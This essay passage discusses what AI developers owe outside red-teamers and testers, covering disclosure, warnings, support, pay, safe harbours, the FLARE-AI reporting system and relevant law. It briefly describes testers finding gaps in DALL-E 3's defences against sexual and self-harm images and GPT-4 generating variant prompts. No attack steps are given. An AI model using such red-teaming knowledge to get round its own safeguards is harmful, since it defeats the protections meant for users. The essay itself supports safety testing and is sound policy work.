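A developer shouldn't use strangers to find a fault it could have found without them, because testing can expose them to abuse. Ahmad and colleagues describe how invited testers of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, found gaps in its defences against sexual images and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI then used its GPT-4 model to write more prompts based on the testers' prompts and to check that the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke its policy. Once a person had found a gap, software could do much of the repetitive checking.

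Closed tests miss a lot, as advocates of release point out, but that only supports releasing a system after closed tests, not instead of them. Developers' duty to keep testing this way before release ends when the tests have mostly stopped finding new faults.

The developer should then disclose what it found. It knows far more about the system's record than a new user, who can't properly agree to the risk or judge whether the bargain is fair without that knowledge. A developer has good reason to keep a working attack secret, but it can describe the output without revealing the prompt. OpenAI puts some details of its red-teaming in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. Few people who just want to try a chatbot will read one, so the developer should put the worst findings on the sign-up page.

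### While people are testing

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that its services may produce "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive Output". That warning would be equally true of a chatbot that rarely swears and one that describes torture every day. A useful warning lets readers change what they do. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder could avoid asking about diets if she knew that the chatbot handled the subject badly.

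Developers should also warn testers of image generators, before they start, about the legal risk of saving evidence. If a system produces a sexual image of a child, a diligent tester will want to save it as evidence, but even possessing it may be a crime. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that few gave any guidance on this.

Testers also need to be able to stop without penalty. In a free demo they can close the page, but someone who leaves a contest early may lose her chance of a prize. An organiser can avoid this by accepting unfinished reports, much as the researchers who studied Korean testers gave full pay to anyone who stopped.

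Limits on exposure are more controversial. Committed testers may need them most, but nobody has properly tested time limits, even on content moderators, so they are a sensible precaution whose benefit is unproven.

The duty to support testers has the most developed justification. *When Testing AI Tests Us* bases it on the right to a safe workplace, which people won partly through public anger at disasters such as the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire in New York. That right makes employers responsible, but many testers have no employer.

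Developers may owe unpaid testers some support. An employer has a duty to support its workers largely because it chooses the work, profits from it and usually knows the dangers better than they do. The same can be true, to a lesser degree, of a developer that asks the public to look for harms. Someone who has seen one vile reply may need only a page of advice and a phone number, but someone who has spent a month testing for child abuse material at the developer's request should have a trained person to talk to.

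### After the report arrives

A developer that asks for help should answer the people who give it. The first reply can be automatic, provided that a later one tells the tester what happened. If the developer doesn't fix the fault, it should explain why, even if it doesn't consider the output harmful, so that the tester can dispute the decision. Ahmad and colleagues go further and write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". That would mean people outside the company helping to decide which findings it must act on.

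Crediting testers costs developers almost nothing, but testers must be able to decline credit, because a report can reveal something private about its author. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports.

Developers owe testers payment for work that they asked for and would otherwise have had to buy. Where each contribution is tiny, developers can share the benefit by releasing data or funding independent research. Publishing the findings also lets other people check what developers did about them, but there is little sign that companies will publish unprompted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Companies were especially secretive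 about how people use their models and what effects this has.

A tester who is hurt doing what a developer asked shouldn't have to bear the consequences alone. People outside the test who are hurt by it have an even stronger claim to a remedy, because they never agreed to any risk.

| Duty | Who supports it most | Who would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Test by less exposing means first | Critics of experimentation | Advocates of release, who think closed tests miss too much |
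| Disclose known faults | Supporters of oversight; critics of experimentation | Advocates of release, to protect secrets |
| Give specific warnings and a way to stop | Critics of experimentation; advocates of release, whose case depends on both | Hardly anyone in principle |
| Limit exposure | Critics of experimentation | Advocates of release; supporters of oversight who want testers to set their own limits |
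| Provide support | Critics of exploitation and of experimentation | Advocates of release, for casual users |
| Reply, and fix or explain | Supporters of oversight | Advocates of release, who want fixes but may resist explaining each decision |
| Give credit | Critics of exploitation | Hardly anyone, if testers can decline |
| Pay or share the benefit | Critics of exploitation | Advocates of release, who count free use as payment; critics of experimentation, who worry about pressure on the poor |
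| Publish findings | Supporters of oversight | Advocates of release, to protect secrets and reputations |
| Remedy harm | Critics of exploitation and of experimentation | Advocates of release, who fear lawsuits |

### How much a developer owes

What a developer owes its testers should grow with how actively it sought the testing, how severe their exposure to harmful material is likely to be, and how much it gains. For example, a developer does not owe therapy to a user who clicks thumbs-down once.

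Someone who asks another person to do something is partly responsible for what happens when they do it. A homeowner who asks his neighbour to clear the gutters owes her a safe ladder. He owes much less to a passer-by who knocks to tell him about a loose tile, though he should certainly thank her. A developer can also ask implicitly, as Meta arguably did by forbidding people to provoke its system but learning from the provocation anyway.

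Severity matters most for warnings, limits, support and remedies, while the developer's gain matters most for pay and publication. Asking someone to test strengthens all of these duties. Scoring each consideration from 0 to 3 and multiplying the scores would be a mistake, because the developer would then owe nothing to someone it had never asked, even if its chatbot had shown her something appalling. The developer could also escape every duty by removing the feedback button and quietly studying everyone's conversations.

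Whatever the scale, developers should give every user an honest account of known faults and should not punish anyone for reporting a fault in good faith.

| Case | How far the developer asked | Likely exposure | Developer's gain | What it owes, besides honesty and no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for a recipe, gets a slur and reports it | Barely; it provides a button | Usually mild | Tiny per report, large in total | A reply, news of the outcome, published totals, and help if the output was severe |
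| Public demo | Openly, but of nobody in particular | Mostly mild, occasionally severe | Tiny per user, large in total | The same, plus closed tests first, a specific warning, shared findings and a point at which it will shut the demo |
| Advertised contest | Directly, with a prize | Depends on the theme, but the prize encourages people to seek out bad output | Moderate per useful report | Pay for every useful report, a running count of entrants, exposure limits, and no waiver of injury claims |
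| Volunteer recruited from a group the system insults | Personally, because of who she is | Often severe | High, since few others can do the work | An offer of wages, screening, a time limit, trained support, a later check on how she is, and a promise to act on her findings |

A developer owes each user of a public demo less than it owes each contest entrant, but its total obligations to demo users may be larger because there are so many of them. With BlenderBot 3, Meta did well at sharing data but poorly at warning users about specific risks. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest fell well short of what developers owe entrants, both in its pay and in its waiver of injury claims.

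Recruited volunteers have the strongest claim on the developer. The Korean study met most of the conditions in the last row, but the researchers didn't own ChatGPT and couldn't promise that anyone would fix it. A developer can make that promise to the volunteers it recruits, and it shouldn't recruit them if it isn't willing to.

### What they promise now

Ahmad and colleagues call for consent, fair pay and mental health resources, which is a significant admission from OpenAI's own staff. But the call takes up one sentence, sets no rate of pay, and covers only organised red-teaming.

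Everyone else is covered by the terms of use, which let OpenAI use their feedback "without restriction or compensation". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also rule out payment. Users rely on the output at their own risk. As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater, so someone with a free account could recover at most $100. Users must usually take disputes to an arbitrator individually instead of joining a class action, unless they opted out within 30 days of creating their account. Children as young as 13 can use the service with a parent's permission, so some people reporting harms may be teenagers.

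Companies commonly limit their liability to customers, and OpenAI lets users keep their conversations out of training and appeal a ban. OpenAI's terms are harder to defend when they also cover people the company has encouraged to report harmful output.

Courts may decide that developers owe users more than this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits, against OpenAI, Google and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users killed themselves. These cases are about deaths, not distress during testing, but a ruling for the families could make it harder to argue that users carry all the risk. The index grades companies on 37 indicators, including whether they run bug bounties, but none measures how they treat outside testers.

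### Unprotected, and sometimes forbidden

Unpaid testers are in a weak legal position. Workplace safety rules mostly protect workers, and unpaid testers usually don't count as workers. They may also be breaking the developer's rules by testing at all.

In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic asks users to report output that seems inaccurate, biased or harmful, but forbids them, without prior authorisation, to bypass the model's safeguards by instructing it to produce harmful output. So the woman who received a slur with her recipe may report it, but trying to provoke it again to see whether there is a pattern would make her report far more useful and put her account at risk. OpenAI also bans users from bypassing its safety measures.

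These rules have a sensible purpose, since people who want help with a crime also try to get round safeguards. But developers have sometimes enforced them against researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to protect the people involved, but it describes the case of one of its authors, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator was copying existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars. The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes from people who went ahead with such research, so it is little guide to how many others were put off.

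A developer might also sue under American laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copy protection. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, checking whether a chatbot makes racist jokes isn't obviously security research.

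### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting a fault promptly and usually keeping the details private for about 90 days. The legal promise is not to sue these testers. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, to restore any account they suspend by mistake, and not to block research because it might embarrass the company.

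To address the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, the proposal would have people judged afterwards on what they did. Anyone who used a fault to hurt people, or never reported it, would get no protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly rejects blanket immunity, and points out that developers can make these promises by contract without waiting for a law.

It matters a great deal who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic kept that decision to themselves, so their promises offered little assurance. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers both sides in a disagreement to common practice in security research. That is reasonable for software flaws, but practice is much less settled for testing whether a chatbot is cruel.

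Developers have only partly adopted these ideas. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the researchers found the scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though many had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research into security flaws. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish in its disclosure policy, but asks to coordinate the timing.

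In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to relax restrictive terms to a limited extent, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. They can show a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so testers can check that they are covered before they begin. The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

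Safe harbours also leave some testers out. Longpre and colleagues suggest having universities and nonprofits approve researchers, which would reduce favouritism by companies but do little for a hobbyist with no institution. A fair appeals process would help her more, though she could use it only after losing her account. A company also can't protect testers from prosecution. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child abuse material may commit a crime even if her intentions are good, so only governments can make that testing legally safe.

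### Getting a report to someone who can act

A tester also has to find the right place to send her report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025 and learned that many AI researchers didn't know about developers' existing reporting channels. The forms also vary in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53.

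Reports also tend to stay with the developer that receives them. OpenAI may pass a report between its own safety and security bounty teams, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault. The person who found the fault has to notify each company herself.

Their system, FLARE-AI, lets her fill in one form and choose which developers, databases and government agencies receive it. The form has six required questions and about 30 in its longest version. The system accepts reports of any kind of fault, a principle drawn from a 2025 paper that Longpre also led. The third question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system directs her to the proper authorities and does not take the report.

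OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their own systems to it. That is welcome, but FLARE-AI can't make anyone reply to the reports they receive. It also suits the researcher who spends a weekend testing better than it suits the woman with the recipe, who needs a thumbs-down button that works properly because she is unlikely to answer six questions about one slur.

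### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with what developers owe the authorities. Its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* gives 2026 or 2027 as the expected start of the requirements for high-risk systems, and describes a duty to monitor systems after release and respond to incidents. Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that normally excludes entertainment chatbots.

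American law offers testers even less. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not for AI safety research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but reserves that term for matters such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees, not volunteers. Neither the European nor the Californian law entitles an unpaid tester to a reply, counselling or pay.

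As a modest first step, legislators could specify that offering volunteer testers safety training, time limits or counselling doesn't count as evidence of employment. Companies could then look after volunteers without fear of turning them into employees. The law would have to be narrow, or companies would use it to avoid paying people who really are employees.

### Would this end open testing?

Developers might object that only rich companies could afford to fulfil all these duties. Ahmad and colleagues concede that even ordinary external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it on a large scale.

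Some of the duties are cheap, however. If a reviewer paid $20 an hour took two minutes to read and answer each report, answering all 2,272 inappropriate-message flags in the BlenderBot 3 data would have cost about $1,500. At the same rate, a chatbot that received 110,000 flags a day would need about 460 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, at roughly $27 million a year, but only a company with an enormous number of users would have that expense. Software could reduce the cost by grouping duplicate reports. The developer would also have to look after the reviewers, because they would be reading the chatbot's worst output.

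Fixed costs are a more serious problem for small developers, because a lawyer charges much the same whether a demo has 500 users or five million. A university team could reduce these costs by using FLARE-AI's open-source form and a standard safe harbour instead of writing its own. It would also owe its testers less if its demo was mild and earned it nothing.

But testing for a small company can harm people as severely as testing for a large one. A start-up that can't afford to look after its testers shouldn't ask them to generate scenes of torture. This will stop some tests, which supporters of public oversight may regret because closed testing by a large company could replace them. They would do better to ask for public money for independent testing than to let small developers neglect their testers.

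### Can't adults decide for themselves?

Most of these duties help adults decide whether to take part. Testers learn more from a specific warning, and being free to stop lets them change their minds. Paying testers and replying to their reports don't restrict them at all.

Time limits and screening override what some people want. Most of the Korean participants wanted to go on past 45 minutes, and they might reasonably have resented being told to go home. For milder material, a developer could suggest a break after 45 minutes and let testers continue if they wish. For the worst material, it should keep a firm limit, because it is deciding what to ask of people and can refuse to ask for more even when they are willing.

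A tester's consent to a risk doesn't settle what the developer owes her afterwards. A tester who agrees to read insults about people like herself usually does so because she expects somebody to act on what she reports. A developer that never reads her report can't excuse itself by pointing out that she was an adult and knew what she would see.
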